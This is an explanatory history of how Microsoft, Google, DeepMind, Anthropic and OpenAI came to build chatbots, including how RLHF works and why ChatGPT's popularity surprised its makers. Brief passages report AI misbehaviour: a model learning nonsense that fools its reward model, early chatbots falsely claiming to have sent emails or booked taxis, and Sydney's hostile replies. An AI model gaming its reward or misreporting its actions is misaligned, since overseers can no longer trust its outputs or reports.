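Scott was arguing for a large investment, so he had a reason to make the gap sound alarming. But he was also admitting his own error to his boss, Nadella, who could easily have checked the six-month figure with the engineers involved. The email is therefore good evidence that an expert had changed his mind, and of why. The published papers had not been enough to persuade him, but he was persuaded after his own company struggled to reproduce one of them and he saw what a rival was doing with the result.

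Scott had come to see that large-scale training mattered commercially and that Microsoft was bad at it, but the legible part of his email doesn't forecast chatbots or what a larger model could do. The email probably had less influence on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI than some accounts suggest. Nadella replied the same day that it explained "why I want us to do this", so he already wanted the deal. Confino (2024) writes that the exchange would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's AI investment, and Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* similarly links it to the first billion dollars Microsoft put into OpenAI that summer.

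Microsoft caught up quickly once it tried. In February 2020 it announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, fifty times as many as BERT.

### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Google had seen the value of language models well before Microsoft did. According to PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in April 2026 that BERT and a later model, MUM, had produced some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. Scott had recorded one of those jumps from outside Google in 2019, which makes Pichai's claim more credible.

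A chatbot is a riskier product than a better search ranking, because the public sees every sentence it writes. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. His team trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations and reported in a 2020 paper that people rated its conversation as more human when its prediction error was lower. Gwern cited this relationship the same year as a hint of what further scaling might bring. Google's team could use it to roughly forecast how well a larger chatbot would talk, while OpenAI had no such method for most of GPT-3's skills.

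Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from early 2023, describes how two Google researchers tried to get their chatbot released. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined De Freitas on the project, and they gave the chatbot more data and compute and renamed it LaMDA. They told colleagues that such chatbots would revolutionise how people searched the internet and used computers. They asked Google to let outside researchers try LaMDA, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to release a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives refused to release the chatbot, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

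The Journal's sources were recalling these conversations after ChatGPT had become famous, and may remember the two engineers as having foreseen more than they did. The engineers' resignations are better evidence. Pichai asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to start a chatbot company. According to Fast Company, Shazeer criticised Google at the time for being too cautious. People don't usually give up senior jobs at Google over a product they expect few people to want. So by 2021 at least two insiders foresaw that chatbots would matter to the public, though nothing shows that they foresaw how fast ChatGPT would spread.

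What Google's executives foresaw is harder to establish. They knew LaMDA could hold a conversation, since Pichai showed two recorded examples at the company's annual conference in May 2021, in which it spoke as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. They held it back mostly because of what could go wrong. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. Google was also in a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, one of its AI ethics researchers, over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. Pichai later gave the example of a parent asking for the right dose of Tylenol for a three-year-old, and said there was "no room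 to get that wrong" (Fortune, 2023).

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. "It's not that they were cautious," he said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He had left to start a rival chatbot company, so he had a reason to make Google look timid, but current and former employees also told the Journal that executives worried about the search-advertising business.

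Google's executives may also have underestimated demand. At the December meeting, Dean said that answering questions in conversation "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022). He seems to have just learned this from ChatGPT's users, although he could have thought so earlier. Feedback from Google's own testers had been discouraging. The novelist Robin Sloan, for example, found its technology impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways", as quoted in Fortune (2023). In 2022 Google let the public try a limited version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which attracted little interest. This was Google's main test of how people would react to a chatbot they could ask anything, but it was a poor one because the demonstration was restricted.

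### Pichai's defence of waiting

Pichai has defended the delay several times. He said that Google had "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", but that the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" than the one the public saw. He also said that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher standard. According to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, he thought the internal version hadn't had enough training on human feedback. In another interview, quoted by NDTV, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later.

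The first part is credible. The 2021 demonstration shows that Google had conceived of a general conversational program, and LaMDA's developers could hardly have prevented all offensive output. The "few months" are doubtful, because Shazeer and De Freitas had been asking since 2020 and there is no sign that Google had set a launch date before ChatGPT appeared.

The decision to wait also doesn't show what Google's executives expected. Two companies can make the same forecast and rightly reach opposite decisions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a startup and Google each give a chatbot a 30% chance of becoming a hit worth $50 billion, and a 20% chance of causing a scandal. The scandal would cost the startup $1 billion. It would cost Google $28 billion, about a tenth of its parent company's revenue in 2022. A hit would also take $40 billion from Google's own search business.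 The expected gains from a release, in billions of dollars, are

startup: 0.3 × 50 − 0.2 × 1 = 14.8

Google: 0.3 × (50 − 40) − 0.2 × 28 = −2.6

On these figures, the startup should release its chatbot and Google should wait. Neither of Google's worries would be enough on its own to stop the launch, since its expected gain would be 9.4 without the threat to search and 3 without the risk of scandal. Pichai and Suleyman could therefore each be describing part of the same decision.

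If the startup launches a hit, Google loses the $40 billion whether or not it launches anything itself. A chatbot that won half the new market would now be worth 25 − 0.2 × 28, or 19.4, to Google, even if it were no better than before. Google's behaviour in early 2023 fits this. On 6 February, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced that it was testing a chatbot called Bard. It said there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, and the preview contained factual errors. Google did have the quality standard that Pichai describes, but how strictly it applied that standard depended on what competitors were doing.

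Pichai also suggested that engineers who used successive GPT models to write code noticed a bigger improvement than people who used them only for language. If so, Google's executives may have underrated OpenAI's models because they focused on how well chatbots handled conversation.

### DeepMind's bet on experience

DeepMind belonged to Google but ran its own research, and its leader, Demis Hassabis, had a principled reason to doubt language models. Before founding the company, he studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region known for its role in memory, and found that they struggled to imagine new experiences as well as to remember old ones. According to a summary of a recent Hassabis biography on tianpan.co, DeepMind's research programme grew out of this work. If intelligence depends on simulating possible futures, it makes sense to train programs that act in simulated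 worlds and learn from the results, as AlphaGo did, rather than programs that only predict text and never act.

In the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby reports that Hassabis had two doubts about language models. The first was that they aren't "grounded", meaning that they have no direct experience of the things words refer to. Hassabis now thinks they pick up grounding second-hand from the people who wrote the text. The second was about how many possible human behaviours there are. In the extract published by UX Magazine, Hassabis says he would once have called the number "semi-infinite", or perhaps 10^50 bits of information.

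A rough calculation shows why that would have made him pessimistic. He mentions that a lab might download fourteen trillion words of text. At five letters a word and eight bits a letter, that is about 6 × 10^14 bits. If describing human behaviour took 10^50 bits, the text would supply less than one part in 10^35 of them. He told Mallaby that the result could easily have been "pathetic", and that he would have expected this. The argument probably fails because people behave in far fewer ways than they could, so a model can learn most of what matters from a tiny sample.

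Hassabis gave this account from memory. A newsletter's *Book Review* quotes Mallaby as saying he negotiated access to Hassabis a week before ChatGPT launched, so the interviews all came afterwards. But hindsight bias would have led Hassabis to remember being more optimistic than he was, and he remembers being wrong. He does have some reason to call language models "unreasonably effective", as he did to Mallaby, because it makes his mistake look like one any sensible person would have made.

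DeepMind's publications, however, show that at least some of its researchers took language models very seriously. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT became popular, DeepMind described Gopher, a model 60% larger than GPT-3. The following spring, its Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, an important question about scaling that DeepMind's researchers understood better than OpenAI had. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, but did not release it.

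It is hard to say when Hassabis joined them. He must have approved of Gopher, or at least allowed it, so by 2021 he thought large language models were worth a lot of money, though he could still have doubted them. According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning's summary of an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis spread DeepMind's bets across every promising direction. A laboratory that makes many bets needs only modest confidence in each. After ChatGPT he clearly thought language models were urgent. He told Mallaby "This is wartime" and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked their tanks on the lawn". DeepMind already had the models, but Hassabis evidently had not expected a rival's chatbot to threaten Google so soon.

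### Belief, risk or research aims

Gwern's explanation fits DeepMind best. In 2020, Gwern attributed a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind, the view that researchers must invent the parts of an artificial brain one at a time, although each part may work better when it is larger. OpenAI held the strong version, that a simple general design would develop new abilities if researchers kept enlarging it. Gwern inferred DeepMind's view from published research and public remarks, and Hassabis's later account of his doubts fits it.

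DeepMind was already willing to pay for scale, but in 2017 it was spending the money on Go. By an OpenAI estimate that Gwern cites, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go. DeepMind even had a hint that training on varied problems could produce something like few-shot learning. Matthew Botvinick, one of its researchers, had found that agents with a memory learned how to learn when he trained them on a series of related tasks. Nobody had designed them to do this, and Botvinick said it couldn't be stopped.

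Different aims explain some of this too. Hassabis wanted to use AI for science, and predicting the shapes of proteins was an obvious place to start. But he also says he expected language models to fail, so aims are not the whole explanation. That expectation had probably shaped his choice of aims.

Gwern's explanation is weaker for Google Brain. Gwern thought the group "too practical and short-term focused" to gamble on scale, and noted that about three months after GPT-3 nobody else had announced a comparable model. That was too soon to conclude much, since even Gopher appeared a year and a half after GPT-3. Google had already trained T5, a model seven times the size of GPT-2, in 2019, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, three times the size of GPT-3.

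In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern now accepted that both Google Brain and DeepMind were making scale a priority, but predicted that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their models directly. In effect, Gwern was now explaining Google's behavior by commercial risk rather than disbelief in scaling. That explanation fit the previous two years well, but Gwern later called the forecast the essay's most important mistake, because ChatGPT pushed the big companies into releasing chatbots.

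People at the same company also disagreed, as Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser did about replacing Google's search index. Insiders had evidence that outsiders lacked, but they could interpret it in opposite ways. Sutskever has said that deep learning needed data, compute and the conviction that they would work together. That is partly true, but he said it after his own conviction had proved right.

Before GPT-3, it was reasonable to doubt from the published evidence that language models would keep improving with scale. Even Gwern, who took scaling more seriously than most, had looked at results from Meena, T5, Turing-NLG and other models and thought the gains were starting to level off. OpenAI may have bet on scale because it had less to lose than its rivals, and not because it was much more confident. It could not match DeepMind's staff or long-term funding, so it was unlikely to win by copying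 DeepMind's research programme. Scaling could have been its best option even if its leaders thought it would probably fail.

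## Did the developers of human-feedback training expect it to produce general assistants?

Some of the developers did, though probably not from the start, and they wrote about assistants mainly as a way to study AI safety. The first experiments, in 2017, taught simulated robots to do backflips. By 2019, researchers at OpenAI had identified conversation as an important use, and in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, Anthropic published a paper that explicitly proposed a general text assistant. The researchers who wrote it therefore can't have been surprised that one was possible. It is harder to establish how valuable they thought it would be, and some of the people involved still disagree about whether they should have known.

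A base model continues a text, which is different from following the instructions in it. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. That continuation makes sense because a web page with one writing exercise often has several. The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The researchers chose the prompt to show this behavior, but it was common enough that people who used GPT-3 had to learn tricks to get around it.

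### How the training works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model first writes several responses to the same prompt, and paid workers pick the best or rank them. Developers could instead ask workers to mark each response out of ten, but people are bad at marking consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried such marking at OpenAI and found that the workers' standards drifted as the model changed (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

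A model may produce millions of responses during training, far more than anyone can read. So the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. For each pair that a worker has compared, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r_w is the score of the response the worker preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ turns the difference into a predicted probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a σ(1), or 73%, chance that a person would choose the first response. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the worker chooses that response, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the worker chooses the other. Training changes the scores more in the second case. This is the Elo formula from the AlphaGo case in different units, with one point of reward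 worth about 174 Elo points.

In the last step, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The danger is that it will find responses that score well only because the reward model has never seen anything like them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

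π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. The scores and probabilities in this example are invented, with β at 0.1:

| Response | Score r | π / ρ | Penalty | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Helpful | 2.0 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Nonsense that fools the reward model | 4.0 | 10^20 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

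When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a test that rewarded cheerful writing, the model continued a love story with "These These These sound flowed instantly".

The penalty also affects what RLHF can achieve. If training worked perfectly, the final probability of each response would be proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

Suppose GPT-3 has a 1% chance of attempting the frog story and a 99% chance of writing something else, and the story scores 0.7 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a story by e^7, or about 1,100, which raises its probability from 1% to 92%. But if the starting model would never write a decent story, ρ is practically zero, and so is the probability after training. RLHF mostly brings out what a base model can already do. To foresee a general assistant, then, someone had to expect both that people's judgements could steer a model and that there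 would soon be a base model capable of a wide range of tasks.

### Backflips, 2017

The method that OpenAI later used on GPT-3 comes largely from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had also trained programs on people's preferences, but on much simpler tasks. In the 2017 project, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the one in which a simulated robot or a video-game player was doing better. The program learned from these choices, without access to the real score.

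With 700 comparisons, the program did almost as well on eight simulated robot tasks as one that could see the score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but it never got past the first level of one game. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, although they had no obvious way to write a formula for a good one. That took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

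"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) focused on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. It said that a better way to communicate such goals would help address the concern that AI systems might pursue something their designers didn't intend. It also called the work "a step towards practical applications" and estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. The researchers were therefore thinking about cost and usefulness from the beginning, but they didn't mention language models or assistants.

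Paul Christiano, who led the project, says he was already planning to use the method on language. His account comes from *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano 2023), a blog post written about eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who would soon build the first GPT, helped him try the method on a language model of the older recurrent type, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Christiano had meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, a timetable he now says was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

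This is a recollection, but it is easy to believe because it describes a failed prototype and a missed deadline. The dates also fit. If he made the plan in mid-2017 and expected it to take about eleven months, a project 2.5 times as long would have ended around September 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues published their paper. He had been writing about the general approach since 2015, when, he says, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He foresaw that the method was feasible but expected it to work on language sooner than it did.

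An assistant for the public doesn't seem to have been the purpose. Christiano wanted to work toward more elaborate schemes, in which AI systems help people judge work too hard to check alone. His colleague Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Both plans need models that can hold a conversation, which gave the two men a reason to work on language well before it was clear that anyone would pay for it.

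### Summaries, 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its cheerful continuations to those of the model without this training 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time.

Summaries went less well. The team collected 60,000 judgements, but the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers". On news articles, 98% of the sentences in the model's summaries were copied word for word from the original. The workers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts, but they liked a copy of the first three sentences even more. The researchers suspected that the workers had used copied text as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the method had succeeded in teaching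 the model to produce what people in a hurry preferred.

One night a programming mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The workers had instructions to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in good English.

Nobody judging by these results alone would have predicted a general assistant within a few years, but the researchers were more hopeful. Three years before ChatGPT, they wrote that learning from people's judgements of language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". They gave dialogue as the best example on the capability side, because it is hard to specify the goal of a conversation without asking the person having it. This shows that the team expected human feedback to make conversational programs better as well as safer, but not that they expected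 one program to help with everything.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) returned to the Reddit posts with a simpler procedure. The earlier project had gathered judgements continuously while the model trained; this time the team collected them in large batches and started from a model already trained on examples of good summaries. Christiano remembers the result as seeming "production-ready". Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and this effort grew into a separate group under Ryan Lowe. If Christiano has the order right, people inside OpenAI saw commercial value in RLHF by about the end of 2020, and acted on it.

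### Anthropic's proposal, 2021

In December 2021 Anthropic, then a new company with several of GPT-3's makers on its staff, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues). The paper's first sentence says that large language models could already do enough for researchers to start working on a "general-purpose, text-based assistant" that would be helpful, honest and harmless. A picture near the start shows the interface, where a person types a request and picks the better of two replies. The caption says that the model can help with any text-based task, a description that would also fit ChatGPT.

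Askell and colleagues foresaw the capability almost a year ahead, which is the strongest evidence against a simple story in which chatbots took their makers by surprise. "Foresaw" may be too strong, since they already had a crude version running. They built it without RLHF, by putting a long prompt in front of an ordinary language model. The prompt contained 14 made-up conversations between a person and a polite, knowledgeable assistant, about 4,600 words in all, which two of the researchers had written without much planning. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, learned to imitate the assistant from the prompt. It often avoided harmful requests, although none of the conversations included a refusal. Askell and colleagues wrote that prompts could perhaps take this kind of work "further than we initially expected".

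Anthropic's researchers still thought that prompting would reach its limits, because a model that imitates a helpful expert may claim abilities it doesn't have, such as booking a flight. So they measured how well models could learn from comparisons between responses. Models trained this way were much better at recognising good responses than models trained to imitate examples when quality varied by degree, as it does with summaries, but had little advantage when answers were simply right or wrong. The researchers presented this work as groundwork for reinforcement learning, and in April 2022 Anthropic published another paper in which it used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

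It is less clear how much commercial value Askell and colleagues expected the assistant to have. Their title calls it a laboratory, and they argue for building it because people can ask a general assistant anything, so any kind of failure can appear and researchers can see it. They warned that their comparisons of training methods might help make AI more capable "without regard for safety", and that research like theirs might help companies deploy such systems. A start-up has reasons to play down commercial plans in a paper about safety, so their silence about revenue doesn't show that they expected none.

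### InstructGPT, 2022

For OpenAI's version, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and gave them prompts that customers had typed into an online test page, along with some that the contractors made up. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, then used it to train GPT-3 on 31,000 more prompts.

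Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the researchers gave it a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the responses of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more, and on a test of common misconceptions it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size. It gave people the kind of response they had asked for, and for most requests this mattered more to them than the larger model's extra knowledge.

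Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned its trainers' tastes. The largest model could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer programs, although such examples were very rare in its training. This result matters most for a general assistant, because nobody can write examples of every task. Ouyang and colleagues called it "exciting", which suggests that they hadn't taken it for granted.

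Like Anthropic, OpenAI presented the work as research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But its researchers also wanted alignment to be commercially worthwhile. Contractors had to judge whether each response would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. By March 2022, the researchers had good evidence of commercial value. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of what GPT-3 had needed, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, more alignment work would be a better investment than training a larger model. They also noted that companies may not adopt a safety method that makes a model worse at other things.

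The prompts from OpenAI's customers were mixed evidence of what people would want next. Only 8.4% were chat, while 45.6% were requests to write something, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were brainstorming. Much of what people now ask chatbots to do was therefore already there in other categories, and someone at OpenAI could have guessed that the public would like a program that did all of it. But the prompts came from people who had got through a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, so many of them probably had some connection to the company. The product also shaped what they asked for. Customers had rarely typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3 because it was bad at following them, so the researchers had to have contractors write the first ones. Similarly, few customers would have tried to hold a long conversation with a model designed to answer one request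 at a time.

### From instructions to chat

In Patel's 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, described how OpenAI came to build a chatbot. He had worked on *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by looking things up on the web. After the first version, Schulman said, it was clear that the next one should be conversational, because people usually want to ask follow-up questions and the program sometimes needs to ask what they meant. His team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon noticed that it was good at helping with computer code.

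The WebGPT paper thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors. Amodei was also the manager who persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback in 2017, when Christiano was thinking of simulating it. People who worried about the risks of AI thus prompted several of the steps that led to ChatGPT.

Schulman's account also shows that OpenAI could easily have taken a different route. The company worked mainly on instruction-following models, because those were what it sold. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and when staff trained it to follow instructions, the results were so good that "people forgot about chat for a little while". But the model was unreliable and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers. Schulman's group eventually combined the instruction and chat training data, and found that the chat models were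 easier to use and better at recognising what they couldn't do.

Schulman gave a practical reason for this. It is hard to explain to contractors what completing a text helpfully means, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the contractors trained the model more consistently. Early versions would falsely write that they had sent an email or called a taxi, and about 30 examples were enough to correct most of that. Schulman said he became excited when he realised that simple methods could greatly reduce faults people attributed to language models in general. He apparently had not predicted this and learned it by building the chatbot.

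By his own account, GPT-2 did not convince him that language models would change everything, and he moved his team onto them only after GPT-3. The account is more credible because it doesn't flatter him. It also means that the person who led the work on ChatGPT was not expecting a general assistant in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at the same company were writing about dialogue.

### Did RLHF hasten commercial AI?

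Christiano's post was partly a defence against some people worried about AI risk, who had accused researchers like him of making AI more profitable in the name of safety, and so bringing the dangers closer. He answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote he added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his own effect on AI progress from 2017 to 2020 was a few tenths of a percent, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

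One reader, whom Christiano calls Oliver, was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's release. He replied under the post that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano disagreed on both points. He said that GPT-3.5 was a much better base model than GPT-3, that ChatGPT was designed for conversation and easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on well-written dialogues, with no reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect.

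Part of this disagreement is about how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation, which Ouyang and colleagues had in a way measured. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good responses. That is a clear advantage, which "nearly as well" understates, but it is smaller than the 85% against plain GPT-3, so imitation had already achieved a good part of the improvement. Schulman's view falls between the two sides. He told Patel that one round of imitating human writing would not have been enough to make ChatGPT, but that several rounds, with people correcting the model's own responses, could have come "pretty close".

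Readers of the post suggested another test, which was to compare OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used full RLHF only on the second. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was modest, but other readers pointed out that OpenAI might have changed the training data at the same time, in which case the difference couldn't be attributed to RLHF alone.

A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Oliver took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't fit to sell, and Gwern added that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to what happens when people try to make a chatbot misbehave. That is a fair criticism of Christiano's comparisons, since Google held back its own chatbot for fear of such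 misbehavior. But the evidence depends on Gwern's guess, and Sydney also searched the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

Oliver and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. Oliver was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Oliver guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Oliver gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, and Christiano gave it much less.

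Oliver also said that he had seen this coming, and that for about two years he had been telling people RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered Christiano replying that a large effect was unlikely, because if RLHF were so valuable, people who cared only about making AI more capable would already be working on it. Oliver acknowledged that he might be misremembering, and he was writing after ChatGPT's success, when anyone would be inclined to remember having been right. If Christiano did make this argument, it was weak, because very few companies had a model as large as GPT-3 in 2021, and people at OpenAI, which did, were already preparing RLHF for its products.

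Christiano's belief that others would have done the work anyway is more persuasive. He gave Schulman's team as his example, and Schulman later described motives that support this belief, including enthusiasm for coding help. Oliver replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had warned him forcefully enough about its commercial effects. Oliver thought an independent RLHF team at another company would be better evidence. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow only partly provides that evidence, because DeepMind had been a partner in the 2017 project.

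In the papers, RLHF's developers said in 2019 that it would make language models more useful, and in 2022 they measured the improvement. None of the papers includes an estimate of how much faster AI would develop as a result, and the people who disagreed about this in private left few records. Christiano had expected more ambitious safety methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he thinks he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. The commercial benefits of RLHF therefore arrived well before the research he had hoped it would lead to.

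## Why did ChatGPT's popularity surprise the people who built it?

OpenAI's staff knew fairly well what ChatGPT could do when they released it on 30 November 2022, but they had very little idea how many people would want it. They had been using a better model, GPT-4, since August, and most of the evidence they had seen of public interest in chatbots was discouraging. Some of them bet on the number of users before the launch. Those bets would be the best record of surprise in the five cases, but they seem to have become public only through articles and a book published a year or more later.

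### What OpenAI thought it was releasing

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a "research preview" and a sibling of its instruction-following model, InstructGPT. It asked users for feedback and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in credits for it. The modest label is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be popular, because a company releasing a program that makes things up has good reason to keep expectations low.

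The company's actions are better evidence. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team prepared the release in a two-week sprint and put it out shortly before the winter holidays. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, planned to come back after the break and see what people wanted from an AI assistant. "If I had known it was going to be a big deal," he said, he would not have released it then. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers were asleep.

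OpenAI was focused mostly on GPT-4. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that the company had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks instead, using an older model, GPT-3.5. The order confused some of them.

Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026) that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one. He thought GPT-4 would obviously change the world, and wanted to release ChatGPT first so that the servers would be ready for GPT-4. He said his "prediction error" was not expecting people to love GPT-3.5.

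If Brockman is right, he foresaw that chatbots would matter but expected it to happen with the next model, GPT-4, about four months later. That recollection is convenient for him because it makes a large misjudgement look small. Roose's article, written before GPT-4 came out, confirms that the company's plans centred on GPT-4, but it doesn't show how many users anyone expected it to attract.

Brockman was blunter soon after the launch. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes, according to Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*. *Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023) reports that, by his own account, he expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". "None of us" is too strong, since The Verge reports that John Schulman and Sam Altman both pushed for an early release. But others still had doubts the night before the release. Mark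 Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten hard questions that night and thought only about five of the answers were acceptable.

### The bets

The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI employees had started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2023). The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. Karen Hao, who co-wrote the Atlantic article, gives a third version in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), in which the guesses go no higher than tens of thousands and the company prepared its servers for 100,000 users.

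These accounts differ on whether anyone mentioned a million, and on whether 100,000 was a guess or a server capacity. The poll and the pool may have been separate, or the person who suggested a million may not have bet on it. Hao's two versions aren't independent of each other, but The Verge's is probably independent of both, because its reporter interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT. In all three, hardly anyone expected more than 100,000 users, and most expected far fewer.

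A betting pool can also show what its members thought unlikely. Suppose the closest guess wins, as is usual, and the highest so far is 100,000. Someone who then guesses 200,000 will win if the total is above 150,000. If the Atlantic's version is right, nobody made such a guess, so presumably nobody in the pool thought a total that high was at all likely. The pool didn't cover the whole company, though. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise the launch had happened.

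More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, by OpenAI's count. That was at least ten times the highest guess in the pool and 20 to 100 times the usual guesses in the poll.

Estimates for the following weeks vary more. Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Weise and colleagues wrote that it passed 100 million users within a few weeks of launch. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a blog post about Roose's article, Willison thought the lower figure much more reliable. The 100 million figure came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison is probably right, though the two figures may also measure different things, since not everyone who visits a website opens an account.

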